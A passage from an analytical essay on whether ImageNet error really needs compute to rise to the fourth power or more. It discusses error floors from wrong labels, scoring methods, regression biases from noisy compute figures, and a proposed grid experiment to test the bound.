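To bring p down to the theoretical minimum of 4, the floor would have to be slightly above 8%, less than a percentage point below CoCa's error, the lowest so far. That is possible, and it would help explain why the record has barely moved since 2022. But with a floor near Guo's 3.8%, p is still more than twice the minimum, and wrong labels explain only part of the gap.

Scoring models on better labels does not have the same effect as subtracting a floor. Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, the error on the original labels fell from 23.9% to 11.6%, a factor of 2.06. On Beyer and colleagues' labels it fell from 17.1% to 9.5%, a factor of 1.81. The models' compute is the same in both cases, so an estimate of p from this pair would be about 22% higher on the better labels. Part of Noisy Student's advantage on the original labels came from better predicting which label the dataset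 had recorded.

The measured error also depends heavily on how predictions are scored. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) studied a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 error of 10.5%. On a set of 20,000 validation images that allows several correct answers, its error was 3.7%, or 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers reviewed them all and found 298 cases where the prediction was correct, the answer was unclear or the label was at fault, which lowered the error to 2.1%.

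The change in scoring thus reduced the error by a factor of five without more training. At p = 4, a reduction of that size would take 625 times the compute. The panel looked only at apparent mistakes, so its review could lower the error but not raise it. The model still had real weaknesses, since a person would find about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes obvious.

### A training set that does not grow

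The fourth-power argument assumes that the data and the network grow together, but ImageNet's standard training set has stayed at about 1.2 million images. For models trained only on these images, n is constant, so a rate of 1/√n implies no improvement. Their error still fell because of larger networks, longer training and better methods. The argument doesn't cover the effects of these changes when the data stay the same.

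More compute can do little to reduce error when the data is fixed. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90, 270 and 900 epochs, and the error was 24.0%, 23.1% and 24.1%, so ten times the compute brought no gain. For the larger ResNet-152, error rose from 22.0% to 22.9%.

They then removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels didn't match a stronger model's predictions, and changed the loss so that the network could assign several classes to one image. With both changes, the ResNet-50's error fell from 23.4% at 90 epochs to 21.5% at 900, which corresponds to a p of about 27. The network had apparently learned the mistakes in the original labels during long training. Neither value of p is evidence about the fourth-power limit, because the network and the dataset stayed the same size.

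The pooled ImageNet data include models trained on far more than the standard set. For example, the vision transformer that Vasudevan and colleagues studied was first trained on about 3 billion images. A regression line through all these models combines the effect of enlarging networks on fixed data with the effect of adding data. None of the regressions in the 2022 revision separates the two effects.

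Another problem with the 2020 regression is that it counted only the operations in one pass through the network. This leaves out the number of training examples, which in theory grows as the square of performance, so the measured exponent of 9 should be compared with a bound of 2. If the number of training images had grown as the square of performance, p for the whole training run would have been about 11.

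### Noise in the compute figures

Compute figures taken from papers are rough. Thompson and colleagues note in their supplement that papers often give the training time imprecisely and rarely mention the hardware's numerical precision. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, which can make the compute wrong by a factor of two. The line that converts network operations into hardware burden is based on only 11 ImageNet models and explains 84% of the variance.

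Random mistakes in recorded compute flatten the regression line, so β comes out too small and p too large. Some models are among those with the highest recorded compute only because their compute is overstated. They actually used less, so their error is higher than it would be at the recorded figure. Similarly, some models are among those with the lowest recorded compute only because their compute is understated, and their error is lower than it would be at the recorded figure.

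The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in recorded compute is real:

measured β = true β × (variance of true log compute / variance of recorded log compute)

In the 2022 data, recorded compute has a standard deviation of about one power of ten. If the recorded figures are typically off by a factor of two, the ratio is about 0.90 and the true p is 10.9 instead of 12.1. If they are typically off by a factor of three, the ratio is about 0.76 and the true p is 9.2.

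Random noise cannot account for much more than 29% of the variance in recorded compute, because recorded compute explains 71% of the variance in log error. Allowing for this noise can therefore lower p only to about 8.6.

### Which variable to predict

Regressing compute on error gives the same lower value of about 8.6 for the 2022 data, and 3.9 for the 2020 data.

Which direction is correct depends on why the points scatter. Predicting error from compute gives the true exponent if the compute figures are exact and a developer's compute budget is unrelated to the quality of its method. Developers with the same budget then reach different errors, so all the scatter is in the error. Predicting compute from error gives the true exponent if developers choose a target error and use whatever compute their method needs to reach it, which puts all the scatter in the compute.

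Neither assumption holds for ImageNet. Some researchers train whatever their processors can handle in a week, while others add compute until they beat the record. Budgets also grew over the years as methods improved, which makes compute look more effective than it is. Adding the year to the regression to account for this raised p to 15.5, which is outside the range between the two directions, so that range is not a confidence interval for the true law.

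Publication bias adds to the problem. A small network rarely gets published unless it performs unusually well for its size. The published models at the low end of the compute range therefore have lower errors than typical networks of that size, which flattens the line and raises p.

The 3.9 from the 2020 data is just below the limit of 4, but it does not contradict the fourth-power argument. It assumes the extreme case in which all the scatter comes from compute, and the limit for operations per pass is 2. For the 2022 data, both directions give a p well above 4, so mistakes in the compute figures alone cannot explain the gap. Combined with an error floor, they could explain much of it.

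### A test that the argument could fail

A fair test needs an error measure that the bound applies to and a known error floor. Researchers could get both by using a large trained classifier as a teacher. They would draw a random label for each image in a large collection of photographs, using the teacher's probabilities for that image. They would then know the true probability of every class for every image, so the RMSE between a student network's probabilities and the teacher's would be exactly the excess error, with no floor to estimate. Sharma and Kaplan used teacher networks in a similar way, but with artificial inputs.

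The drawback is that another neural network may find such labels easier to learn than human ones, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with human labels. They would then need to estimate the floor separately, for example by having a second team label a sample of the test images by the original procedure. Fitting the floor and the exponent together from one curve is risky because different pairs of values can produce nearly the same curve. With a floor of 5% and a p of 4, or a floor of 2.7% and a p of 5, the error falls from 38% to 8.3% as compute grows 10,000-fold. The two curves never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points over that range, and poor tuning of a few runs could hide a gap that small.

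The training runs should form a grid in which both the size of the network and the amount of data vary. ImageNet's standard training set is barely large enough for this. Hestness and colleagues found that the power law for ResNets began at about 25 images per class, and the standard set has about 1,200 per class. That is a 50-fold range of data, or a 2,500-fold range of compute if compute grows as the square of the number of images. A 10,000-fold range of compute would need about 2.5 million images, which the full ImageNet collection of 14 million could supply.

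Researchers should tune the learning rate, regularisation and number of epochs separately for each cell of the grid. Poor tuning makes the line too steep if it affects the small networks and too flat if it affects the large ones. Compute should include every pass over the data, including those in pretraining. Researchers should report the compute used for tuning separately. If each network size gets the same number of trials, tuning multiplies the total by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged.

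The grid would also separately test the premises behind the two squares, which are that RMSE falls no faster than n^(−1/2) and that the best network grows at least in proportion to the data. A p below 4 could come from a failure of either. The second already looks doubtful, because the best network in the ResNet experiments grew only as n^0.573.

Finally, the researchers should set aside the largest runs, predict their error from the smaller ones, and check the prediction. The fourth-power argument would fail if the confidence interval for the excess RMSE's p lay entirely below 4, p showed no sign of rising towards the top of the range, and the largest runs matched the prediction.
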